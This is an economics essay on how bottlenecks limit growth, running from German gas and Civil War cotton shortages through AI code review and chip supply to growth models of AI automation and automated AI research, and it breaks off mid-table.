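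The outcome was much closer to Bachmann and colleagues' forecast than to the warnings of collapse, but the conditions differed from those they had modelled. The gas stopped months later than in the scenario debated in March, which gave Germany time to fill its gas stores and find other suppliers. The winter was mild, and the government spent heavily to limit the economic damage. The loss was also larger than the small fall in GDP suggests when measured against prewar forecasts, which had put growth in 2022 at about 4 percent. The economy grew by less than 2 percent, though gas was only one of several reasons for the shortfall.

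The episode supports Hirschman's and Rosenberg's view that people find ways around a visible shortage. It is consistent with the earthquake evidence, because high prices and several months of warning prompted German firms to adapt, while an American plant waiting for a Japanese part had neither.

### The income share of computers

Jones and Tonetti take the fall in computers' share of American business income, from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, as support for a σ below one. But the fall is smaller than a low σ would predict. If the price of computing had fallen by 90 percent relative to other inputs, and computers had kept doing the same tasks, a σ of 0.3 would have reduced their share to about 0.9 percent. The drop to 3.0 percent would imply a σ of about 0.84, which still makes computers a complement to other inputs but allows far larger gains from cheap computing.

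New tasks for computers could reconcile the figures, since they raise the share. The observed fall could therefore result from a low σ and many new tasks, or from a σ close to one and few new tasks. To tell which, an economist would need a separate measure of how many tasks computers took over.

The share could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to σ. Most firms own their computers, so statisticians estimate what the machines earn, partly from how fast computers lose value. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a $1,000 computer that loses 40 percent of its value in a year has to earn $450 that year to cover its cost, while one that loses 25 percent has to earn only $300. If computers began to lose value more slowly after 2000, their estimated income would have fallen even if firms owned just as many. Some computing may also have moved outside the American business sector, to phones that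 households own or to data centres abroad.

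## How fast effort reaches the next bottleneck

Even when an input can be replaced, it stays scarce until someone does the work of replacing it. Hirschman, Rosenberg and Hughes expected shortages to attract investors and inventors. Kornai described scarcity that lasted because socialist firms absorbed new capacity as fast as it appeared. In Baumol's example, it lasted because musicians could not play a quintet any faster.

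A remedy can be late because nobody has noticed the bottleneck, because the people who noticed it have little to gain from removing it, or because new capacity takes years to build. Better statistics can help people notice a bottleneck sooner, and a subsidy can give them a reason to remove it sooner, but neither shortens the time needed for construction.

### British mills without American cotton

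The American Civil War is a good test of how fast inventors respond to a shortage, because it hit a whole industry with the same one at once. Britain grew no cotton, and in 1860 it imported 77 percent of its supply from the United States and 17 percent from India. After the war began in April 1861, the Union Navy blockaded the Southern ports. Output in the British cotton industry fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or had their hours cut.

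India's share of Britain's cotton imports rose to 34 percent in 1861 and 74 percent in 1862, but British mills were badly equipped for Indian cotton. Hanlon (2014) reports in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* that the seeds were small and clung to the fibre. Indian hand machines often failed to remove them, and American saw gins cut the fibres to pieces. Middlemen also added dirt or salt water to make the cotton heavier. Cleaning therefore became a new bottleneck. It required gins to separate the seeds, openers and scutchers to loosen and clean the compressed fibres, and carding machines to remove the remaining dirt.

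Hanlon compared British patents for these three kinds of machine with patents for 19 other kinds of preparing and spinning technology. Before the war the three accounted for 4 to 6 percent of the total. Their share rose above 15 percent during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back at 6 percent by 1867. Relative to the others, they averaged about 3.5 times their pre-war level. To check whether this was chance, Hanlon repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible sets of three among the 22 kinds, and hardly any showed such a large rise. Patents that their owners later paid to renew, which were probably more valuable, rose by a similar factor, though that result is less certain under a stricter test.

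The easiest improvements came first. Patents for carding machines rose earliest, those for openers and scutchers peaked in 1862–63, and those for gins peaked in 1863–64. Engineers could often improve a carding machine by changing a part. During the war, one large manufacturer, Dobson & Barlow, took orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines. Gins often needed a new design, and British firms had little experience making them. Dobson & Barlow had made none before the war, then went through four designs in four years.

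The new machines seem to have worked. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted about 22 percent of their Indian cotton in 1862 and 15.5 to 17.9 percent by 1866–68, assuming that the switch to Indian cotton caused all of the increase in waste between 1860 and 1862. Price changes are also consistent with this. Early in the war, Indian cotton became cheaper relative to American cotton, as one would expect because it had become relatively more plentiful. From October 1862 its relative price recovered, and it stayed at or above the pre-war level for about a decade although Indian cotton was still plentiful. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become more plentiful relative to American cotton, but inventors gave them little attention, and their relative prices mostly stayed low.

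The price began to recover before gin patents peaked, which this explanation does not easily account for. Hanlon replies that many carding machines and openers were already patented by then, and that traders could store cotton for up to a year in expectation of better machines. He also accepts that some of the inventions may have come from learning by doing, as engineers gained skill by making machines in larger numbers.

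Inventors mostly improved the technology for using Indian cotton, the substitute for American cotton. The theory of directed technical change predicts this when two inputs replace each other easily, and one earlier estimate put the elasticity of substitution between Indian and American cotton at 1.96. Inventors responded within a year but did not end the shortage. Until 1865, British mills used much less cotton than they had before the American Civil War, and production recovered almost as soon as the war ended.

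Conditions also favoured a fast response. The shortage of American cotton was obvious, and Britain already had a large textile machinery industry. Many people in the trade also expected the South to grow less cotton after the war, without slavery, so a machine for Indian cotton looked like a lasting investment. The American plants that lost their Japanese parts in 2011 had no similar prospect of a long-term return from adapting to the shortage.

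### Suppliers that fall out of step

Most bottlenecks are harder to notice as they form than a naval blockade. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson argue in *Bottlenecks* (2024) that American industry developed one over several decades, as some suppliers improved much faster than others. For example, slow progress in batteries can hold back a car maker even when its other suppliers are improving quickly.

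Acemoglu and his co-authors measure imbalance as the variance of productivity growth among an industry's suppliers, weighted by how much the industry buys from each. Suppose an industry buys equal amounts from two suppliers. If the productivity of both grows by 10 percent in five years, the variance is zero. If one grows by 20 percent and the other not at all, the average is still 10 percent but the variance is 0.01. They tested whether an industry's own total factor productivity (TFP) grows more slowly in the second case, using data on 462 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007 and 42 other industries from 1987.

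In the preferred estimate, doubling the variance of suppliers' TFP growth is associated with about 0.9 percentage points slower TFP growth in the customer industry. In these data, the average manufacturing industry's TFP grew only 1.8 percent in five years. With suppliers' average growth held constant, the customer's TFP tended to grow faster when its weakest suppliers grew faster, and more slowly when its strongest suppliers did.

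The variance of TFP growth across manufacturing industries roughly tripled after the mid-1970s, largely because TFP grew much faster in computers and electronics than in other industries. The paper calculates that if TFP growth had stayed as even across suppliers as it was in 1977–87, manufacturing TFP would have grown by 6.5 percent in 1997–2007 instead of 3.3 percent. The lagging industries that reduced growth the most included pharmaceutical preparations, printed circuit assembly and turbine generators. The customers held back included makers of surgical instruments, gas engines and industrial valves.

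A shock that hits an industry and its suppliers together could produce the same pattern without any bottleneck. To test for this, Acemoglu and colleagues predicted the imbalance among American suppliers from productivity in France, Germany and Britain, and the estimate barely changed. This rules out purely American shocks, but a new technology that spread through all these countries at once could still bias the estimate. They call their magnitudes suggestive and "far from definitive".

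Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, make a more damaging criticism. Most data on American productivity show a slowdown after the early 1970s, a recovery in the mid-1990s and another slowdown in the mid-2000s. The paper's manufacturing data look very different, so its analysis explains little about these turning points. When they repeated the analysis with better data, though divided into fewer industries, imbalance among suppliers appeared, if anything, to help growth.

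Broad categories can hide a bottleneck, since a slow battery maker is averaged with faster firms. That could explain why the effect shrinks in the coarser data, but it less easily explains why the effect changes sign. The theory is also hard to reconcile with the mid-1990s, when computers were advancing much faster than other industries and productivity growth was picking up. For now, the claim that imbalance caused the slowdown is plausible but unproven.

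If the paper is right, effort may have been slow to reach the lagging industries because, as in the paper's model, a supplier earns nothing extra from the innovations that its progress makes possible for customers. Rosenstein-Rodan's underground railway likewise did not capture the rise in land values it created. A lagging industry may also have harder problems to solve, in which case moving researchers there could lose more than it gains. The paper cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it does not show that the imbalance was a mistake.

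Its own history of batteries fits the second answer fairly well. Batteries were a known bottleneck before the 1970s. The lithium-ion battery dates from 1973 and improved during the 1980s, yet the first Toyota Prius, in 1997, used an older nickel-based battery to assist a petrol engine. Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* quotes the three economists' prediction, which they call "perhaps even rash", that productivity as a whole should take off quickly once lagging industries catch up.

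### More code, few more reviewers

Software companies recently hit a bottleneck that formed within months. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product.

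In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, they compared the change in each developer's output after first using the tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using the tools and kept rising with use. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026.

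Writing code had been the slow step, and then review became a bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many without comment as before. The shares and the growth in volume together imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds. If the company had insisted that 39 percent of pull requests still receive comments, its output could have grown to only about 1.7 times its earlier level unless reviewers commented on more.

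The company thus relieved the bottleneck mainly by accepting a substitute for human review, and it is unclear how good that substitute is. Developers did not undo merged changes more often than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. If those problems appear in two years, the company will have postponed part of the review work instead of saving it.

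Developers apparently did not double their count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces to game the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The size of AI's contribution is less certain, partly because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption between 14 and 42 percent. The AI models also improved during the study, and the researchers could not separate the effect of better models from that of more practice. When they tested for the effect of an invented model release in August 2025, they found one as large as the effects of the real releases.

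This site was also close to ideal because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new code repositories. In repositories created before 2022, the gain was about 12 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Evidence from public code is milder. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80 percent of pull requests without traceable AI use received a human review, about the same as in early 2024. For AI-written pull requests, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. A small number of prolific contributors may therefore account for most of the unreviewed code.

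The step after review can be slow too. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. If both figures described the same projects, Amdahl's formula would imply that coding makes up about 36 percent of the work behind a release. Instant coding would then raise releases by only 56 percent. But releases vary in size, and developers may be putting more software into each one.

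At He's company, noticing the new bottleneck was probably the longest of the three delays. The official target counted merged changes, which went up whether or not anybody had read them. Once managers turned to automated review, it spread within months because they didn't have to build anything. Adding experienced human reviewers would have taken much longer.

### AI hardware

Chips and power stations take far longer to add than software. In 2023 the reported bottleneck in AI hardware was advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Mark Liu, then chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said in September that the company could meet only about 80 percent of demand for packaging and expected the shortage to ease in about a year and a half. In May 2024 the Korean firm SK Hynix said its high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors depend on, was sold out for that year and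 almost sold out for the next. By November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was worried about electricity and said the company could end up with chips in storage that it had nowhere to plug in.

The earlier shortages had eased less than this order suggests. In July 2024 TSMC expected packaging to stay tight through 2025, even though it was expanding capacity rapidly. A firm that meets 80 percent of demand and then doubles its capacity ends the shortage only if demand has grown by no more than 60 percent in the meantime. The memory shortage worsened again, and in December 2025 the American manufacturer Micron expected supplies to remain tight beyond 2026. Packaging and memory were both still scarce when attention moved to electricity.

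The industry quickly noticed these shortages, and high prices gave suppliers a strong reason to invest. They could still hesitate, because a memory factory ordered at the top of a boom may open in a slump, but most of the delay came from construction. Liu estimated eighteen months for packaging. Micron started building a memory factory in Idaho in 2023 and planned its first output for 2027. American power projects completed in 2023 had typically waited almost five years after requesting a grid connection.

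The three remedies would take about ten years in total if each started only when its shortage became the worst one, but five if they all started together. This is an argument for balanced growth, provided someone can forecast demand five years ahead.

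## Growth models of AI: whether some tasks stay with people

If some essential task always needs a person, output eventually grows only as fast as the number of people and their skill at that task, however many machines do everything else. New factories can end a shortage of memory chips, but not a shortage of people. Forecasts from models of AI-driven growth differ greatly depending on whether the models include such a task and how soon machines take over the others.

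### Spreading machines over tasks

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the basic model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treat AI as the latest stage of automation. Slides from the Hoover Institution (2025) name textile looms, steam engines, electric power and computers as earlier stages. Production takes many tasks, which are complements. Machines do a share β of them and people do the rest. If σ is 0.5 and each group divides its effort evenly among its tasks, output is

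Y = 1/(β²/K + (1 − β)²/L)

where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers, in units that make one machine as good as one worker. With a single worker, the formula gives:

| Tasks done by machines | Output with 9 machines | Output with unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4 |
| 75% | 8 | 16 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |

When machines can do only half the tasks, even an unlimited number of machines barely raises output. Automating more tasks helps much more, because the worker can concentrate on those that remain. But with nine machines, automating more than 90 percent of the tasks would lower output, because the machines would be spread too thinly.

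This model can explain why a century of automation did not make growth accelerate. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by a constant x percent a year, and machines keep pace, output per worker grows by about x/(1 − σ) percent a year. With x at 1.7 and σ at 0.3, that is 2.4 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), summarizing an essay by Jones, reports that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, as electricity, engines and computers spread.

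Aghion and his co-authors took the pace of automation as given and assumed that neither machines nor people got better at any individual task. They noted that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated both production and research.

### What automation contributed in the past

Jones and Tonetti assume that machines and people improve at each task at different rates. A firm gives a task to machines once they can do it more cheaply than people. At the moment of the switch the two cost the same, so switching saves nothing at first. Suppose a job costs $100 whether a clerk or a machine does it. If the machine then improves 3.6 percent a year faster than the clerk would have, and wages and machine prices stay the same, after twenty years the job costs about half what it would have cost with the clerk.

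Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) therefore has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any growth from other sources. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the baseline is −0.1 percent a year, and the sum is −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year. The official statistics subtract the gains from schooling before calculating TFP, so education may have raised output even though the baseline is near zero.

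Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Machines would have become extremely cheap at their old tasks, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing instead of rising to 42 percent. Further improvement in machines would then have added very little, according to the formula, and the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth.

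That figure is very uncertain. In a talk in February 2026, Jones and Tonetti put automation's contribution to past growth at around half. In the March draft, the share is 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and 134 percent if σ is 0.5. It can exceed 100 percent because productivity would have fallen without automation. The calculation also depends on the assumption that firms tend to automate the tasks that take people the most labour. This is plausible because machines are often good at things people find hard, such as long calculations, but nobody has measured it across the economy.

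The estimate of how many tasks firms automated is the weakest part. No statistical office counts these tasks, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then asked it what share of each task machines did in different years, and took a simple average. For private business, the average rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. They plan to repeat the exercise to see how consistent the answers are.

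The results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the accounting no longer shows that machines improved much faster than people, because the minimum gap falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The draft gives no figure for lost growth in that case. The 87 percent is best read as the result of one set of assumptions, including ChatGPT's estimates from economic history.

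### Infinite productivity in a third of the economy

Before turning to the future, Jones and Tonetti work out what happens if some tasks become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

About two thirds of American GDP goes to labour. Suppose half of that pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. Then s is one third, and at σ = 0.3 output rises by a factor of 1.5^0.43, or 1.19. (The draft prints a gain of 18 percent instead of 19.)

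The same complementarity makes losses larger than gains. If the output of those cognitive tasks halved instead, GDP would fall by 31 percent. Jones therefore warns that AI could do harm sooner than it does good, since an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system.

The gain of 19 percent assumes that the accountants and programmers whose work is now free do nothing else. Suppose instead that they move, as the shirt makers in Baumol's example moved to cutting hair. If all the freed inputs go to the remaining tasks and are just as productive there, those tasks have 1/(1 − s) times as many inputs as before. Output is multiplied by that factor as well, so the exponent rises by one, to

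σ/(1 − σ) + 1 = 1/(1 − σ)

and the gain becomes 78 percent. An intermediate case is perhaps more realistic. The freed workers might take up the manual work that people still do, but be unable to add anything to the tasks that existing machines perform.

| What the freed workers do | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% |
| Join the people doing manual work | 48% |
| Add equally to all remaining tasks, including those of machines | 78% |

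Spread over twenty years, the first gain adds 0.9 percentage points a year to growth and the last adds 2.9, which would more than double the American growth rate. How well programmers can retrain as nurses and electricians therefore matters about as much as σ. Jones and Tonetti cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, and a reply in which Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7 points.

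Jones seems to have become more pessimistic about σ since March. In the version of his essay that Conversable Economist summarises, automating all cognitive work raises GDP by 19 percent, even though that work makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2. With full reallocation, the gain would be 138 percent.

### Two forecasts

For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines quickly and people slowly. Ideas also get harder to find. Once the stock of ideas has doubled, it takes eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate. Research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, so automating production also automates research. This creates a feedback loop in which automation raises output, higher output supports more research, and research leads to better machines and more automation.

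They run the model with two rates of machine improvement. In the slow case, machines keep improving as they have in American business since 1950, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the fast case, machines everywhere improve as they did in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. In the March draft, growth in the slow case reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. In the fast case, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. This result means that nothing in the model stops growth from accelerating, not that anyone expects infinite income.

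Jones presented newer figures in May 2026, when he renamed the fast case "Moore's Law Everywhere".

| | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Slow case: growth around 2075 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Slow case: income per person in 2060, compared with steady growth | +13% | +15% |
| Fast case: growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Fast case: growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |

In January, Jones and Tonetti forecast a 19 percent gain in income by 2060 in the slow case. The slow forecast has since moved up or down by a few points, while the fast one has sped up considerably. A lower σ alone would slow growth, so if the later versions do use 0.2, other assumptions must have changed too.

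The simulation of the fast case starts in 2020, with growth already at 4.2 percent in the March version, but the American economy has not sustained that pace since. The result is therefore better read as a forecast that income would explode about forty years after the whole economy began to behave like computer manufacturing.

The slow case is also less reassurance for sceptics than it looks. Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, Φ, which is roughly

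Φ = (people's rate of improvement + x/(1 − σ)) / growth of output

where x is again the share of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. If Φ is above one, growth explodes. If it is below one, growth per person eventually settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. Jones and Tonetti calculate a Φ of 2.06 for the fast case and 0.95 for the slow one. With population growing by 1 percent a year, the slow economy is therefore heading for growth of 19 percent a year, although it takes far longer than a century to get there. That destination is very sensitive to Φ. At 0.9 it would be 9 percent, and at σ = 0.5 the rough formula gives a Φ of 1.3, so even the slow case would end in an explosion.

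### Three long-run outcomes

All of this assumes that the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Jones and Tonetti also consider two alternatives.

If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes at either speed. If about 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth first accelerates, then falls back to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which the researchers assume is 0.5 percent a year. Tasks they think may need people for at least several decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom.

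In the slow case, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so no one could tell from American growth over the rest of this century whether any tasks would stay with people for good. Capital's share of income would not help much either, at least at first. Automation raises this share and cheaper machines lower it, and in the intermediate case the two effects roughly cancel out, keeping the share near 36 percent.

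Even a permanent bottleneck can leave people very rich. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up 95 percent of the economy. At σ = 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold if nobody changes jobs. If all workers, who earn two thirds of GDP, move into the remaining 5 percent and are equally good at those tasks, the tasks get thirteen times as much labour and output rises about 48-fold. Output then grows very slowly from that higher level.

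### If machines can replace all labour

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued the opposite, that AI able to replace human labour throughout the economy could plausibly make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Their main reason is that an economy could then build more labour, as it builds machines. When a country doubles its machines but not its workers, output rises but falls well short of doubling. If it can also double its workforce by building more AI, output doubles. The additional workers also produce more ideas, which all the others can use at the same time.

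The numbers in Jones and Tonetti's model show how strong this effect is. The stock of machines grows at

share of output invested × output per unit of machines − wear

They assume that the economy invests 20 percent of output, 5 percent of machines wear out each year, and there are initially 0.4 units of output for each unit of machines. Together, these give growth of 3 percent a year. As long as people are essential, adding machines lowers output per machine because workers become scarce. Once machines can do every task, adding more no longer has this effect. Making machines twice as productive then raises growth to 11 percent, and making them four times as productive raises it to 27 percent.

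Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to the argument that AI will cause explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but also that nobody should be highly confident of explosive growth. The argument is strong if AI can replace labour everywhere. Jones and Tonetti agree about that case, since growth in their model becomes explosive when machines can do every task, but the two papers disagree about whether and when that will happen.

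GATE, a model that the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, is designed to forecast the transition as well as its outcome. In the model, investors buy computing power, and as computing power and algorithms improve, AI can do a larger share of tasks. Meanwhile, the tasks left to people limit output, and investing very quickly costs extra. Users can change the assumptions, including how much computing it would take to automate everything. GATE can therefore show how high returns would draw money into AI and bring full automation closer. But since users supply the amount of computing required, the model cannot show that any amount would be enough to care for the dementia patient.

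### How soon the last human tasks could go

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's model but rejects its timing. He expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because he thinks robots will match a typical human at general physical work by about 2030. He thinks AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned from one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they would hardly show this change.

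This is a fair criticism of any forecast that extends a historical trend. The computer industry's record is also an odd guide to such a change, because it shows how fast automation advanced when engineers had to design a machine or write a program for each task. A robot that could learn new jobs by itself might remove much of that work.

Still, the critic's timetable requires much faster automation than in the past. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19 percent of business tasks in 2023. That share would halve every 41 years at the average rate of automation since 1950, and every 17 years at the rate they use for computer making. To cut it to 1 percent in a decade, firms would have to automate about a quarter of the remaining tasks every year, roughly six times the rate in computer making.

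If they managed it, the formula x/(1 − σ) would imply that labour's effective productivity rose by around 40 percent a year. But machines would then become the bottleneck. If an economy has machines and buildings worth two and a half years of output and invests a fifth of its output, it adds only 8 percent to that stock each year, before subtracting wear. To grow by 30 percent a year, it would have to invest far more or get much more out of each machine. Forecasting growth therefore requires more than forecasting when robots can do a job.

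There is less evidence on robots than on software. Bayesian Investor relies partly on a graph from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which shows AI completing ever longer tasks. But METR's tasks are done at a computer, and Bayesian Investor is the one claiming that the pattern extends to physical work. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after they completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the American military research agency, in 2005. This example shows how long the last few difficult situations can take, but it doesn't prove that the next technology will be slow.

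### Human work that does not limit growth

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo questions whether it matters if some tasks stay with people. He considers a world in which computers could do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work. Live theatre is probably supplementary, because the economy could keep growing with the same number of actors.

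In Restrepo's model, the economy automates all the bottleneck work as computing power grows. People may still do some supplementary work, but economic growth then follows the growth of computing power. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If the computing power needed to replace an hour of someone's labour could earn $30 elsewhere, the wage for that hour would be about $30. People might earn more than they do today, but their share of total income falls towards zero.

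The distinction somewhat weakens arguments that rely on lists of tasks machines will never do. Professional sport is on Jones and Tonetti's list, but a shortage of footballers seems unlikely to stop anyone from building power stations. Dementia care is less clear. If people insist on human carers and want more care as they grow richer, Baumol's slowdown applies. Whether a task is supplementary depends on what people want, which Restrepo's model cannot predict.

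### The bottleneck after labour

Even robots that can do every task need physical inputs. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe how physical production might catch up with AI. At first, AI systems would direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers and build factories that make more robots. They estimate that such a system could double in size about once a year with present physical technology. At that rate, a million robots would become about a billion in ten years. They think growth could be much faster if the system could eventually build machines on a microscopic scale.

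The models differ in what they allow to run short along the way.

| | Complements | What can grow | What limits output next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion, Jones and Jones | Tasks | Machines and the share of tasks they do | The remaining human tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks | Machines and ideas; population by 1 percent a year | The remaining human tasks; no separate limit on energy or land |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Labour and capital, with AI counted as labour | AI workers, capital and ideas | Discussed as an objection |
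| GATE | Tasks | Computing power, other capital and better methods | Human tasks until AI can do them all, and the cost of investing quickly |
| Restrepo | Kinds of bottleneck work | Computing power | Only computing power, once bottleneck work is automated |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots, factories and the people they still need | Robots and factories | Human hands, then the time factories take to copy themselves |

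None of these models covers a shift from a shortage of people to a shortage of, say, copper. Bayesian Investor expects energy and similar limits to take over from human labour after about 2030, but mistakenly claims that the elasticity of substitution (σ) stops mattering at that point. It matters for any scarce input. Suppose an input that makes up 5 percent of costs cannot expand at all, while everything else doubles every year. At σ = 0.3, output can never exceed 3.6 times its starting level, which is less than two doublings. At σ = 0.5 the limit is 20 times, and at σ = 0.83 it is more than 2 million times.

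Few inputs are fixed, since robots could also dig mines and build power stations. But if a new copper mine takes ten years to open, factories that double every year will use up the existing supply long before then, unless someone starts on the mine early or finds a way to build robots with less copper.

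## Automated AI research: whether computing power holds it back

AI research might accelerate without new copper mines or factories. Better software gets more out of existing chips, so AI systems that could do researchers' work might keep improving their successors on the same hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this progress a "software intelligence explosion" if it keeps getting faster.

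The loop starts when AI systems find a more efficient algorithm. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who find the next improvement sooner. But the easiest improvements come first, so each one takes more research than the last. Forethought estimates that the software efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, probably faster than the research effort behind it has been growing. If so, progress could speed up even as improvements get harder to find.

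### The condition for acceleration

Whitfill and Wu describe the improvement of algorithms with the equation

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a constant, and F combines research computing power K and research labour L into a single measure of effort. If φ is below one, each further percentage improvement is harder to find. The exponent λ, which is at most one, accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work at the same time.

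Once AI can replace human researchers, L is the number of people plus the number of AI researchers that the available chips can run. Doubling A doubles the second number. Suppose φ is 0.4, λ is 0.8, computing power and labour have equal weight, and AI researchers far outnumber people. The elasticity of substitution σ between computing power and labour then decides what happens in the long run:

| σ | Effect of doubling A on research effort | Time for the next doubling |
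|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Almost none, because computing power is the bottleneck | 52% longer |
| 1 | Rises by 41% | 15% longer |
| Above 1 | Doubles | 13% shorter |

In the last row, if the first doubling takes six months, the formula reaches infinite quality in just under four years. Real algorithms would hit some limit before that.

More generally, when σ is above one, progress accelerates if φ + λ is above one. When σ equals one, progress accelerates if φ + (1 − γ)λ is above one, where γ is the weight of computing power. When σ is below one, φ alone has to be above one. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

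### Epoch's objection and Davidson's replies

Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea for a better training method works. If a laboratory's chips can test 50 ideas a month, a thousand extra AI researchers may mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that models in which only labour drives progress overstate the case for explosive progress. Better software may do little to reduce the computing power that experiments need.

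In another post, Epoch AI quantified this by borrowing an estimate of 0.7 for σ between capital and labour in American manufacturing. It argued that at that value the acceleration would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson reconstructs the argument in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* and finds it implies that research could reach at most about six times its present speed.

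He doubts that a figure from manufacturing applies to research. Such estimates measure the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers might also become smarter and think faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company, though so small a sample is weak evidence. Researchers can also run smaller experiments or stop unpromising ones early, which has no clear equivalent in a washing machine factory. A laboratory may also have several routes to better AI, such as improving its data, and needs only one that uses little computing power.

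Davidson's range for ρ, from −0.2 to 0, rests mainly on his judgement of how fast research could go with unlimited superintelligent researchers and today's chips. He finds a maximum below ten times the present speed implausible, which rules out values of ρ below about −0.3, and he doubts that the maximum is below thirty times. He accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower maximum.

The table shows the speed of research at different values of ρ, with computing power fixed and equal weights.

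| Research labour | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 20 | 66 | 316 |

Davidson concludes that which value in his range is used makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That seems to understate the difference, since results from the two ends of the range already differ by a factor of three after a thousandfold increase. His overall forecast is more cautious, giving a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improvements alone could, within a year, have the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training computing power.

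### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu based their two estimates of σ in AI research on 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They combined estimates of headcount and of the computing power used for training with the rental prices of chips, and took wages from company accounts, job advertisements and similar sources.

One specification uses raw computing power, and the other uses the number of near-frontier experiments the laboratory's research chips could carry out, meaning training runs at the scale of its biggest models.

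| | Raw computing power | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
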